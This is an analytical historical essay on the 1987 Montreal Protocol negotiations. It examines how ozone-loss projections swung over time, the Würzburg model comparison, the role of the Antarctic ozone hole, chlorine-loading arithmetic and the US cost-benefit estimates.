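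Johnston and colleagues wrote that one should not be "unduly surprized" if a loss of 7 per cent calculated in 1985 became 4 or 12 per cent in 1988. For given future emissions, they put the recognised uncertainty at perhaps as little as a factor of four, but wrote that they could not quantify the effect of reactions nobody had thought of. They listed reactions on the surfaces of sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere among the possible omissions. In laboratory vessels, some of these reactions were slow between gases but fast on surfaces.

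Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, tried to measure part of the uncertainty by running a one-dimensional model 329 times, each time picking reaction rates at random from within their experimental margins of error. With emissions held at the 1985 rate, the average ozone loss was 6.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.5, so losses near zero and near 12 per cent were both quite possible. When they kept only the 125 runs that matched measurements of three gases in the real stratosphere, the average fell to 3.0 per cent and the standard deviation to 2.2, though these figures were for emissions at the 1980 rate. The screening made both a large loss and zero loss look less likely at constant emissions.

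By 1986 the growth of emissions had become at least as important to the projections as the chemistry. UNEP's summary of the assessment gave a global ozone loss of under 3 per cent over 70 years if CFC-11 and CFC-12 emissions grew by less than 1.5 per cent a year, and 10 per cent if they grew by 3 per cent a year. Unlike the 5 to 8 per cent figure, these allowed for increases in the other gases. Someone could therefore accurately quote the same assessment for a small loss or a large one.

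Past production figures did not settle which growth rate to expect. Reporting companies made over 7 per cent more of the two chemicals in 1984 than in 1983, which suggested rapid growth. But the 1984 total was close to that of 1977, so production had hardly grown over seven years.

### How each side used the swings

The academy's 1976 report supported the Molina–Rowland hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. A month later, two American agencies proposed to phase CFCs out of spray cans anyway. Five months after the high estimate of November 1979, the EPA announced that it intended to freeze all American CFC production. At about the same time, a British government report said that too little was understood for such estimates to mean much.

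Industry used the model projections when they began to show less ozone loss. Sherwood Rowland complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) that CFC producers had "jumped all over those low numbers" as a reason to carry on. Donald Wuebbles, who ran the Livermore model, thought the public and the press had acquired a false sense of security. In his opinion, only people's perception of the problem had changed since 1974. Both men favoured taking the danger seriously, so their description of industry's tactics is not neutral, but it fits the timing.

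Sceptics kept citing the swings in the projections after the treaty. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, said that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and that by 1984 the academy had concluded that total ozone might even increase. The first claim is fair for 1975 to 1981. The second needs qualifying, because an increase was possible only when modellers included growth in other gases. For CFCs alone, the academy still projected a loss in 1984.

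Supporters of controls favoured projections that assumed CFC production would grow. An EPA working paper of 1985 projected an ozone loss of as much as 60 per cent by the middle of the next century if production grew by 4.5 per cent a year, and 26 per cent by 2075 if it grew by 2.5 per cent. Many scientists thought these projections too high, and Wuebbles's own were lower. But he agreed with the EPA that projections should account for growth, and called the usual assumption of constant emissions "silly" when production was rising.

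Estimates of ozone loss had either fallen sharply or hardly changed by 1986, depending on which figure is taken as Rowland and Molina's original forecast. Reason gives that forecast as a loss of 7 to 13 per cent over a century. The Los Angeles Times gives 20 to 30 per cent, but later in the same article describes a range of 4.9 to 9.4 per cent as only a little lower than the pair's first predictions.

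The swings were good reason not to rely on a single percentage, but they were poor evidence that the danger was small. The low estimate of 1984 rested on the same kind of chemistry as the high estimate of 1979 and was just as open to revision. The Livermore result for CFCs, unlike the one for aircraft, was also an ozone loss in every year that Johnston and colleagues cite, though its size varied almost fivefold.

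### Why UNEP called the modellers to Würzburg

At the Vienna session in February 1987, the American delegation circulated an EPA analysis of how different controls would affect ozone. It came from a single, simplified model, and the other delegations had no results from other models to compare it with. Mostafa Tolba later recalled that the European and American delegates had left Vienna with quite different predictions. UNEP therefore asked modellers to run the same emissions through their own models and compare the results before the next session. The modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April.

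The record of the meeting, UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), lists seven experts: Guy Brasseur from Belgium, Ivar Isaksen from Norway, G. Jenkins from Britain, and Malcolm Ko, Nien Dak Sze, Robert Watson and Donald Wuebbles from the United States. Peter Usher of UNEP chaired the meeting.

They compared five models. Wuebbles's at Livermore, Sze's at the company Atmospheric and Environmental Research, and Brasseur's at the Belgian Institute for Space Aeronomy were conventional one-dimensional models. Isaksen's, at Oslo University, was two-dimensional. The fifth, by Peter Connell of Livermore, was a simplified version of the Livermore model, so the five were not fully independent. The experts used it as their "work-horse" because it was quick to run.

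UNEP chose the control options with Winfried Lang, the Austrian chairman of the Vienna Group, and based them on his draft of the treaty's central article. The EPA then estimated the emissions under each option. In cases 1 to 8, developing countries could keep increasing their use, and only some of them observed a ceiling of 2.5 times the current world average per person. In the table, "the three CFCs" are CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113. The last column gives CFC-12 emissions in 2050; in 1985 they were about 430 million kg.

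| Case | Controls on industrial countries | Compliance, per cent | CFC-12 in 2050, million kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1986 levels | 80 | 1,290 |
| 2 | As case 1, with faster methane growth | 80 | 1,290 |
| 3 | As case 1 | 100 | 1,050 |
| 4 | Freeze the three CFCs | 80 | 1,290 |
| 5 | Cut the three CFCs by 25 per cent | 80 | 1,170 |
| 6 | Cut the three CFCs and two halons by 50 per cent | 80 | 1,100 |
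| 7 | As case 6, with faster methane growth | 80 | 1,100 |
| 8 | As case 6 | 100 | 820 |
| 9 | Worldwide freeze of all halocarbon emissions from 1990 | Whole world | Held at 1990 level |

For case 1, the models projected an ozone loss of 1.7 to 3.3 per cent by 2020 and 6.1 to 10.2 per cent by 2050. For case 9, the loss stayed under 2 per cent. In the four cases for which the experts compared all five models, the projected losses agreed to within a factor of two. The two-dimensional model gave the largest global losses. The simplified model, which was the main one used and which the Americans' opponents might have distrusted, gave the smallest.

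The models' results differed much less for chlorine than for ozone. Their estimates of chlorine's increase over 70 years differed by less than 10 per cent, so negotiators later had a quantity they could limit without settling the ozone figure. Total chlorine in the runs reached 16 parts per billion in case 1 and 8 in case 9, compared with less than 3 at the time.

### Why a freeze let emissions triple

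Under Case 1, which looks moderately strict, CFC-12 emissions still rise from 431 million kg in 1985 to 566 million in 2000, 754 million in 2020 and about 1,290 million in 2050. The freeze applied to only part of the world. The EPA estimated that industrial countries accounted for 78 per cent of CFC-12 use in 1985. If only four-fifths of that complied, the freeze held down about 62 per cent of world use, and nearly all the rest could grow. The experts gave the average growth rate as 2.5 per cent a year, which multiplies a quantity by five in 65 years.

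Cases 1 and 3 differ only in how well industrial countries comply, so comparing them shows roughly where the increase came from. The split below assumes that shares of emissions matched shares of use in 1985 and that compliant countries' emissions then stayed level.

| Source of CFC-12 | 1985, million kg | 2050 in case 1, million kg |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries that comply | 270 | 270 |
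| Industrial countries that do not | 65 | 310 |
| Developing countries | 95 | 710 |
| World | 430 | 1,290 |

This is only approximate, because emissions lag behind use and the figure for developing countries implies somewhat faster growth than the quoted average. But most of the projected increase came from countries that had used little CFC-12 in 1985. The 6 to 10 per cent loss also reflected emissions of chemicals that case 1 left alone. Emissions of CFC-113 rose sixfold, and emissions of halon 1211 rose from under 3 million kg to nearly 50 million.

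Even under the stricter controls of case 8, in which industrial countries halved their use with perfect compliance, world CFC-12 emissions almost doubled. The experts described the resulting ozone loss as significant. Cases 6 to 8 are the closest of the nine to what governments adopted that September, although the treaty only froze halons and limited developing countries after ten years. On these assumptions, halving industrial countries' consumption would slow the ozone loss but not prevent it.

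Nobody knew well how much CFC developing countries already used. The experts asked for simpler scenarios to test how much this affected the result, and UNEP issued the findings in an addendum on 24 April. In two of the scenarios, the industrial countries froze all the long-lived halocarbons while developing countries' use grew by 3 per cent a year. If developing countries had started with 25 per cent of the world total, world use in 2050 would be about 2.5 times its 1985 level. If they had started with 10 per cent, it would be about 1.6 times. The experts concluded that future ozone loss depended strongly on this starting share. Only the simplified Livermore model ran these extra scenarios, so nobody compared its results with those of the other models.

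### What agreement between the models could show

The experts warned that the models could agree and still be wrong. They pointed out that the models treated chemistry and sunlight in similar ways, so a significant change in understanding could shift all their projections together, up or down. The spread in case 1 therefore did not show that the answer was right to within about 30 per cent.

They also gave a more basic caution: "No model has yet been adequately validated against the real atmosphere." They noted that the models still had to reproduce, for example, the present distribution of ozone. They added that unexpected changes might occur and that the treaty might need a way to respond quickly, and later events confirmed this warning.

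The experts considered the choice of scenario the largest single uncertainty in the exercise. Changing the assumed growth of methane altered the projected ozone change in 2050 by about half a percentage point in two models and by up to one point in two others. Moving from case 1 to case 9 altered it by at least four points. But this comparison covers only the uncertainties the experts could vary, so it leaves out the effect of any reaction missing from the models.

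The comparison was useful because it ruled out one government's peculiar model as the main source of the February dispute. If European and American modellers got similar results from the same emissions, their governments' conflicting predictions must have come largely from different assumptions about emissions. Negotiators could inspect and debate those assumptions without training in chemistry.

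### Tolba's use of the result, and the objections

Tolba drew a bolder conclusion when he addressed the Geneva session on 27 April. According to UNEP's record, he told delegates that each modeller had run all nine cases, and that the models mostly differed by less than the margin of error in each. He argued that it was therefore no longer possible to oppose regulation "on the ground of scientific dissent".

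Tolba overstated the evidence a little, since the experts had compared all five models on only four cases. His point about margins of error was also weaker than it seemed. If the models differed by less than each one's own error, nobody could use the differences to discredit a particular model, which helped him. But the narrow spread then didn't show how wrong they might all be, because each model's error was larger than the spread.

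The argument was still a good answer to the excuse he had feared, because a government could no longer say that its scientists' models contradicted the Americans'. It could say that all the models might be wrong, but it would then have to explain why they were likely to overstate the danger rather than understate it.

Usher's summary to the delegates was also more encouraging than the experts' own. He told them that regulating CFCs could protect the ozone layer, and that a true global freeze on fully halogenated CFCs would keep the loss under 2 per cent. The experts had written that every strategy they examined would still lead to some loss. The freeze in case 9 was broader than the one Usher described, or any that a government had proposed, because it also covered halons, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and CFC-22, in every country.

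Japan's delegate regretted that UNEP had not invited his country to Würzburg, and said that a Japanese expert would have to examine the report carefully. The complaint was reasonable because the meeting was meant to produce a common scientific basis. Four of the seven experts were American, and the EPA had written the emissions scenarios. UNEP planned to send the report to its coordinating committee on the ozone layer for an opinion, but the negotiators received it first.

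In the scientific sub-group, European industry representatives questioned the scenarios' projected growth rates and the share of current production that developing countries used. An EPA official replied that he thought the projected growth of halons, and of all the chemicals in developing countries, was probably too low. The sub-group, which had a Soviet chairman, generally endorsed the Würzburg conclusions. It added that every model had projected a global ozone loss of at least 1 per cent in every scenario, including the complete freeze, though the loss would be greater if methane or carbon dioxide grew more slowly and smaller if they grew faster.

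UNEP's report of the session records no objection to the chlorine chemistry. By then, participants were arguing about how many refrigerators and spray cans people in poorer countries would buy over the next sixty years, a question on which atmospheric chemists had no special authority.

### Speculative or well founded?

The percentages were "speculative", to use Benedick's word. The projected loss of 6 to 10 per cent in case 1 depended on consumption in 2050, on models that nobody had properly tested, and on there being no important unknown reaction. The result of a similar standard calculation had fallen from 19 to 5 per cent in two years. No minister could responsibly have treated such a figure as a forecast.

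There was much better support for the more general claim that continued growth in CFCs would cause a substantial loss of ozone. That claim rested on an established reaction cycle, measured increases of the gases in the air, and estimates of future chlorine that hardly differed between models. The concentration in case 1, 16 parts per billion, was in the range where the 1985 models had projected a loss under any plausible increase in the other gases. At about half that concentration, results from some of the same models left it unclear whether total ozone would rise or fall. The case against letting chlorine grow several times over was therefore considerably stronger than the case that any particular cut would keep ozone safe.

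The basis for acting is, on balance, better described as "well founded", provided that refers to the direction of the danger and not its size. To believe that unrestrained growth was harmless, a government had to expect either that all the models greatly overstated the harm or that demand for CFCs would stop growing by itself. Both were possible, but the British, American, Belgian and Norwegian modellers had given no reason to expect such an error, and industry's own production figures for 1984 did little to suggest that demand would stop growing.

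## Whether the Antarctic ozone hole was really left out

In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick says that the negotiators deliberately ignored the Antarctic ozone hole because no theory could yet explain it. The hole was the only large ozone loss that anyone had measured, and the models that governments relied on in 1987 had failed to predict it. Benedick's wider argument depends partly on the hole having been ignored. If it influenced governments anyway, they were responding to visible damage as well as to a forecast, and the treaty is a weaker example of acting before harm appears.

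### The finding of 1985

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s. Their spectrophotometer compared two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The ratio between them gave the amount of ozone overhead. At ground-level pressure, the ozone overhead in October would have formed a layer about 3 mm thick in the 1960s and about 2 mm thick by 1984. The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1987) reported in a newspaper column that the three hesitated to publish until similar losses turned up "over Argentina". She probably meant the Argentine Islands, where Britain had a second Antarctic ozone station.

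In May 1985 the three scientists published *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica Reveal Seasonal ClOx/NOx Interaction* in *Nature*. The title named a cause, an interaction between reactive compounds of chlorine (ClOx) and nitrogen (NOx). They reasoned that the cause was probably chemical because chlorine had risen while the winds of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged. They also plotted the fall in ozone against the rise in CFCs, and the curves matched well, but so would the curve of anything else that had risen steadily since the mid-1970s. The reactions they proposed, between gases, turned out to be too slow to remove so much ozone in a few weeks.

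### Three explanations

By 1987 researchers were considering three main explanations. The first blamed chlorine, with help from clouds. In the polar winter, a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica, which cools below about −80°C, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Sherwood Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that the two main inactive chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

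HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine molecules into atoms, which attack ozone. The clouds also lock up nitrogen in nitric acid, so it cannot bind the chlorine again. The ordinary chlorine cycle would still be too slow, because it needs free oxygen atoms, and these are scarce low in the stratosphere under a weak sun. Chemists therefore proposed cycles that do without them, such as this one:

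ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

The net effect is that two ozone molecules become three of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine is free to start again.

Other researchers thought that moving air had caused the hole and that no extra ozone had been destroyed. They proposed that the returning sun warmed the polar air and made it rise, so that ozone-poor air from below replaced the ozone-rich air over Antarctica. A change in circulation in the late 1970s could then have produced the hole without CFCs.

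The third explanation was the solar cycle. The sun was unusually active around 1980, and solar activity creates nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere. If these sank over the pole in winter, they could destroy ozone in the spring. By 1987 this theory was in some difficulty, because the sun had become quiet and the hole had not closed, although its supporters could argue that the nitrogen oxides took years to clear.

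Each explanation predicted a different mixture of gases inside the hole. Nitrous oxide helps distinguish between them because it comes from the ground and breaks down slowly in the stratosphere. Air that has recently risen therefore contains much more of it than air that has sunk from high up.

| Explanation | Chlorine monoxide in the hole | Nitrogen oxides | Nitrous oxide | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
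| Chlorine and clouds | Very high | Very low | Low | Hole persists while chlorine stays high |
| Air movement | Near normal | No special change | High | Hole varies with the circulation |
| Solar cycle | Near normal | High | Low | Hole shrinks as the sun quietens |

The best test was to measure these gases and ozone together, at the right height, while the hole was forming. If ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, and nitrous oxide levels showed that the air had not come up from below, the first explanation would be hard to reject.

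Researchers had part of this evidence before the treaty was signed. Teams on the ground in Antarctica had measured some of the gases in 1986. On 30 July 1987 a group from the State University of New York wrote in *Nature* that its observations left "little doubt" that chlorine chemistry was directly involved. The observations did not show how much of the ozone loss chlorine had caused, or rule out a contribution from the winds. A much larger expedition was about to leave. *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press* of 4 August 1987, describes plans for more than 160 scientists, pilots and support staff, and for a research plane to fly into the hole at about 20 km. The expedition reported its findings two weeks after the signing.

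### Why supporters of controls might avoid it

A delegate who wanted deep cuts had good reason not to rest the case on the hole. If he had told the conference that CFCs were destroying ozone over Antarctica, and the aircraft had then found that air rising from below was the cause, his opponents would have said that the main evidence for the treaty was false. The older argument about chlorine and global depletion would have been no weaker, but few ministers would have distinguished between the two. The risk was serious for the Americans, who were divided at home. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes intense disputes between American agencies over the treaty position throughout 1986 and 1987.

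Basing controls on the hole would also have given governments good reason to wait a few weeks for the expedition to explain it. And a delegate who relied on model projections could hardly present the hole as proof of the danger without admitting that the models had missed it.

Debora MacKenzie, a journalist at *New Scientist*, published much of this argument on 3 September 1987, five days before the final talks began. Reviewing a television documentary about the hole, she wrote that it "may not have anything to do with CFCs", whereas their role elsewhere was much better understood. She regretted that the programme had focused on Antarctica, but thought such an unexpected event was a reason for extra caution. These views are compatible because the unexplained hole, although poor evidence that CFCs had caused damage, was good evidence that the atmosphere could change in ways the models did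 not predict.

Governments that opposed deep cuts also had a reason to keep quiet about the ozone hole, since the expedition might find that chlorine was causing it. Avoiding the subject protected both sides from a result that neither could predict. This may help explain why nobody seems to have fought over leaving it out.

### Who decided, and when

UNEP's reports of the three sessions between December 1986 and April 1987 contain no agreement to exclude the hole. American government sources and later interviews with officials, scientists and negotiators support Benedick's account, and they credit the strategy to the United States. Heads of delegation could have agreed privately to exclude it. According to UNEP, Tolba negotiated the control measures with them in informal consultations in April, and the only record of those discussions is a summary.

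One delegate later remembered a decision not to use the information about the hole, but compared it to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. The delegate also recalled that Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who had led the international assessment, showed pictures of the hole at the start of the Montreal talks. Watson told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann that NASA's satellite maps had impressed the delegates, especially those from the European Community. Both accounts are recollections, and Watson had a stake in whether his presentations mattered. Still, the accounts agree, and they qualify Benedick's claim more than they contradict it, because the hole could be left out of the formal argument even if everyone taking part knew about it.

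Benedick also has a stake in the answer, because a treaty driven by the hole would be less useful to him as a precedent. He puts the proof well after the decision. In his 2001 address, he says that the "smoking gun" linking CFCs to the hole was proven in March 1988, six months after the signing. Some experts were satisfied sooner. According to the notes to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told a Senate hearing in October 1987 that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the hole.

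### What people said at the time

The hole came up in the negotiations. At the opening of the first session, in December 1986, UNEP's deputy director, William Mansfield, spoke of the "Springtime hole in the ozone layer", which had been deepening over Antarctica for ten years. He also cited reported losses over northern Europe and rising CFC emissions, and concluded that governments should take early steps. Argentina's delegate then expressed concern about the growing loss near the southern tip of South America. He raised the issue again in February, telling the meeting, according to UNEP, that the depletion extended almost to his country's southern border.

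The negotiators' briefing papers also covered the hole. UNEP's summary of the assessment described it, and the full assessment included NASA's satellite maps of it in colour.

The Antarctic ozone hole does not appear in the reports after February, including UNEP's account of the April session. At that session, Argentina's delegate spoke about fairness to developing countries and access to new technology. New Zealand's delegate, whose country also lay close to the affected region, presented a programme of cuts over ten years. The scientific sub-group did warn of larger losses at high latitudes, but it based this warning on two-dimensional models, which had not predicted the hole. An agreement among delegates to avoid the subject would explain the omission, but these reports are short summaries, and Argentina may have made its point twice and then turned to other issues.

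The summary of the UNEP report on the Würzburg meeting does not name the hole, and warns only that "unexpected and unexplained changes to the atmosphere may occur". Yet three of the seven experts had published on rival explanations for the hole. Wuebbles had helped write the paper on cloud chemistry, and Malcolm Ko and Nien Dak Sze had helped write a 1986 paper that explored air movement. The experts' report was about the effect of different controls on global ozone, and they had no accepted way to include the hole in that calculation.

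Outside the talks, people were less reserved. The *Press* article gave the newspaper's own judgement that scientists' growing concern, particularly since the discovery of the hole, had hastened the protocol. Tom Clarkson, an atmospheric chemist who represented New Zealand in the negotiations, was more guarded. He compared the link between CFCs and ozone loss to the link between smoking and cancer, which was difficult to prove although the evidence was building up.

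Meadows wrote four days later that the hole had shocked the scientific world and started "a terrific burst of research, environmental activism, and international meetings". In her account, it roused people who then put pressure on governments. She did not say that delegates had used it in their arguments. On 6 September, two days before the final talks opened, the British newspaper *The Observer* ran the headline "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made", though most scientists were less certain than the headline implied.

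The British government was still cautious after the expedition announced its first results. On 26 October Lord Belstead, an environment minister, said in a written answer (Hansard, 1987) that the latest evidence pointed strongly to CFCs, but that "the global implications are still unclear". The distinction was fair, because the treaty was meant to prevent global depletion, and chemistry that needed extreme cold and polar clouds might not matter much over Europe.

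The statements from 1987 therefore support a narrower claim than Benedick's. Delegates mentioned the hole, and some observers already believed that it had sped up the treaty. But UNEP's reports do not record any delegate using it to justify a particular percentage, date or list of chemicals. Later summaries often miss this distinction. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, says that the discovery of the hole spurred governments to agree to the 1987 controls. The discovery may have made them more willing to negotiate, but that does not show that it affected the terms.

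### Chlorine loading as an argument

The hole might have influenced the terms indirectly, through chlorine loading, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. Nobody needs to know how chlorine destroys ozone to calculate how fast it accumulates. For a gas with concentration C, annual emissions E (in the same units) and average lifetime L:

dC/dt = E − C/L

The second term is the amount sunlight removes each year. If emissions stay constant, the gas accumulates until removal equals emissions, at a concentration of E × L. To stop it accumulating now, governments would have to cut emissions to C/L.

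The figures in the 1985 assessment allow a rough calculation. The air held about 400 parts per trillion of CFC-12, and the concentration was growing by 5 per cent, or 20 parts, a year. With a lifetime of 110 years, sunlight removed 3.6 parts a year, so emissions must have added about 23.6. Holding the concentration steady would have meant cutting emissions to 3.6 parts a year, a reduction of 85 per cent. The same method, with a lifetime of 75 years for CFC-11, gives the following results.

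| | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in 1985, parts per trillion | 230 | 400 |
| Cut in emissions needed to hold it there | 79 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Eventual concentration if emissions are frozen | 1,090 | 2,600 |
| Eventual concentration if emissions are halved | 550 | 1,300 |

Even if every country had halved its emissions at once, the amount of CFC-12 in the atmosphere would eventually have more than tripled. This calculation assumes constant lifetimes and emissions that match the average implied by the 1985 growth rate, but small errors in either would not change the main result. The result also does not depend on the hydroxyl measurements that had made the ozone projections change so much.

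This was a powerful argument for anyone who distrusted the models, because a sceptic could dismiss the predicted ozone loss as exaggerated much more easily than deny that chlorine would keep rising. The hole strengthened the argument even while its cause was unknown. If such a large, unexpected loss could occur at the existing level of chlorine, it seemed unwise to let that level multiply and trust a model to predict the result.

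The negotiations did include the idea that ozone responds to the stratosphere's total chlorine and bromine "loadings", which was the April sub-group's first conclusion. The Würzburg experts had warned that chlorine would still grow significantly if controls covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. Both groups used the idea mainly to argue for covering more chemicals. In December, Canada had made a related proposal that governments decide on an acceptable global level of emissions and then divide it fairly. That proposal was about sharing the burden and did not depend on the ozone hole.

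Chlorine loading probably helped bring CFC-113 and the other long-lived CFCs into the treaty. It evidently did not determine the size of the cuts, because stabilising chlorine would have required cuts of around 80 per cent, and governments agreed on 50.

### Three scholars' accounts

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin accepts that the negotiators formally excluded the hole, but argues that it still had an important influence because it created a sense of crisis and made precautionary action easier to defend. She emphasizes "knowledge brokers", people between science and government who select and interpret findings for policymakers. They could present the same uncertain evidence as a reason to wait or to act, and chlorine loading helped them argue for action. Litfin's account fits the odd fact that the hole was widely known but not officially discussed. Its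 weakness is that a change in how people talk is hard to measure, and several delegates were talking about precaution for other reasons, such as the long lifetimes of CFCs.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives more weight to authoritative scientific assessment. He finds all the records of the negotiations consistent with the claim that negotiators did not consider the hole, though that does not prove it. Mansfield and Argentina's delegate did mention the hole, so "consider" has to mean something like "use in deciding on controls".

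Parson's explanation fits the Würzburg comparison, which largely ended the dispute over whose model was right. An authoritative assessment can end such a dispute by making some objections embarrassing to repeat. But the explanation cannot easily account for the final figure of 50 per cent, since the same assessment supported projections of both small and large ozone losses.

Peter Haas's account centres on an "epistemic community", a transnational network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials. He argues that its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and companies, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded individuals and sometimes gained control of the channels through which decisions passed. In his view, their greatest achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation facing every other government and firm. He based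 the study on more than 35 interviews and on UNEP and State Department files.

Haas's account explains how a scientific argument could get from a laboratory into a negotiating text, but it risks being circular. His network included Watson, Tolba, Benedick and senior EPA officials. If the network included the people who made the policy, it is not surprising that its members got the policy they wanted. It would be more informative to ask whether scientists changed the minds of officials who did not already agree with them.

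All three scholars have to explain why governments could not agree on controls in March 1985 but did so thirty months later. Many of the experts in Haas's network were already active in 1985, so the network's existence alone cannot explain the change. The other possible causes are hard to separate because they came close together. The British published their finding in May 1985, the international assessment appeared in 1986, and CFC production was growing again. The three accounts differ most on what would have happened without the hole. Litfin's implies a later or weaker treaty, while Parson's implies much the same treaty, and Haas's probably does too, provided the network had still persuaded the US government and DuPont.

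### How to separate text from mood

The best evidence that the hole influenced the text would be a cabinet paper or a set of instructions from 1986 or 1987 in which an official changed a percentage, a deadline or the list of chemicals and gave the hole as the reason. American agency files are a promising place to look, because officials who wanted cuts of 95 per cent had to defend them at home and may have used arguments there that they avoided in Geneva. Papers prepared for European ministers before the Community accepted deeper cuts are also promising.

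The Protocol's provisions are a weaker test of the hole's influence. They include no emergency procedure or ceiling on chlorine, either of which a treaty shaped by the hole might have contained, and the text does not mention Antarctica. The Protocol does let the parties tighten controls after scientific reviews, which partly meets the Würzburg experts' request for a prompt response. But the American and European proposals of December 1986 had already included regular reviews, so it is uncertain whether the hole led to this feature.

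News of the hole reached all the governments at about the same time, yet the United States proposed near-elimination in late 1986 while the Community was still offering a production limit. Something other than the hole must explain that difference. The hole could still have made every government somewhat more willing to settle. If it influenced the mood in this way, countries with different interests would have moved in the same direction without changing the reasons they gave for particular controls.

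To detect that, historians would need diaries, private letters or interviews from before the expedition reported. Later interviews are a poor substitute. When Haas conducted his between 1988 and 1990, everyone he asked about the hole already knew what had caused it.

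## Whether the agreement ran ahead of industry, the public and self-interest

National interest is an obvious explanation for why the American and European governments began the negotiations so far apart despite having the same scientific evidence. If controls were cheap for the United States and expensive for Britain and France, each government may simply have asked for what suited it, and precaution may have been a respectable justification. Benedick's account holds only if the treaty was a harder choice than that, made before the governments' industries wanted it and, in most countries, before the public cared.

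### What the United States stood to gain

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that US officials pushed for the treaty because it was a very good bargain for Americans. He points out that in 1983, when the United States first supported international controls, it asked other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans. It had banned most of these uses at home five years earlier, so the proposal would have cost Americans almost nothing.

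For the treaty itself, Sunstein relies on figures that the economist Scott Barrett took from an EPA analysis. They cover only US costs and benefits, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | All parties carry out the Protocol | The United States carries it out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits of cutting CFCs are about 170 times the costs if everyone takes part, and about 65 times if the United States acts alone. Sunstein and Barrett conclude that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. If so, ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all would do better if they cooperated. The United States had no reason to cheat, and the treaty mattered to it mainly because other countries' cuts would add to the benefit.

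Almost all the benefit came from avoided disease. The EPA projected that without controls, more than 5 million Americans would die of additional skin cancers by 2165 and more than 25 million additional cases of cataract would occur. With a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, it projected 200,000 deaths and 2 million cataracts. These numbers depended on projections of ozone loss.

| Projected ozone loss, per cent | No controls | United States alone | Protocol |
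|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2100 | 50 | 49 | 1.2 |

If the United States had acted alone, it would mainly have delayed ozone loss. Its cuts would have prevented about five percentage points of loss by the middle of the century but only one point by the end, because other countries' emissions would have overtaken them.

The estimate of a 50 per cent loss without controls assumed that CFC use would keep growing for generations. The small loss projected under the Protocol also looks optimistic. At Würzburg, only a worldwide freeze on every halocarbon had kept the projected loss under 2 per cent. The EPA was probably assuming that nearly all developing countries would join and comply. The link between ozone loss and cancer was uncertain too. According to Sunstein, a 1971 estimate was 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year for each 1 per cent of ozone lost. The EPA's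 figure for the United States was 20,000 by September 1986, when UNEP held a workshop on CFC controls at Leesburg, Virginia (UNEP, *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop*, 1986).

The EPA also had to decide how much a death in 2100 should count in 1987. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, writes that officials gave later generations the same weight as the present one, a principle called intergenerational neutrality. On that basis, he says, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured controls.

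A later estimate suggests that much of the benefit the EPA expected from the Protocol lay in the distant future. Sunstein reports worldwide figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, in which the Protocol prevents 333,500 skin cancer deaths by 2060. That is about 7 per cent of the deaths the EPA expected it to prevent in the United States alone by 2165. The two studies used different methods, but much of the gap must come from the extra century.

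Even so, the American result was hard to overturn. Discounting at 3 per cent a year from 1987 shrinks a benefit that arrives in 2100 by a factor of about 28, and discounting at 5 per cent shrinks it by about 250. If all the benefits had arrived in 2100 and the EPA had not discounted them at all, they would still have exceeded the costs after discounting at 3 per cent, though not at 5. The real margin was wider, because the EPA had already applied a low discount rate and some of the benefits would come much earlier. Doubts about the science also had to be very strong to reverse the result. If the projected harm was either entirely real or entirely imaginary, controls were worth their cost once the chance that it was real exceeded about 0.6 per cent, or 1.5 per cent for the United States acting alone.

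This calculation compares controls with no controls ever, so it leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. James Hammitt of the Rand Corporation had addressed that option at Leesburg. UNEP reports that he found delay was cost-effective if ozone depletion was improbable and early controls were cost-effective if it was probable, and that the discount rate affected the result. A benefit of $3.6 trillion therefore does not by itself show that a self-interested government had to act that year.

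### How much did the calculation matter?

The EPA's figures describe the terms governments agreed in September 1987, so in this form they cannot have produced the American proposal of December 1986. Economic analysis probably had more effect in the middle of 1987, when the Office of Management and Budget was resisting strong controls and the EPA was defending them. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then reported that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, by either industry's estimate or the EPA's. This account comes from Benedick, who called the study "a major break". He is a good source here because he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the role of economists.

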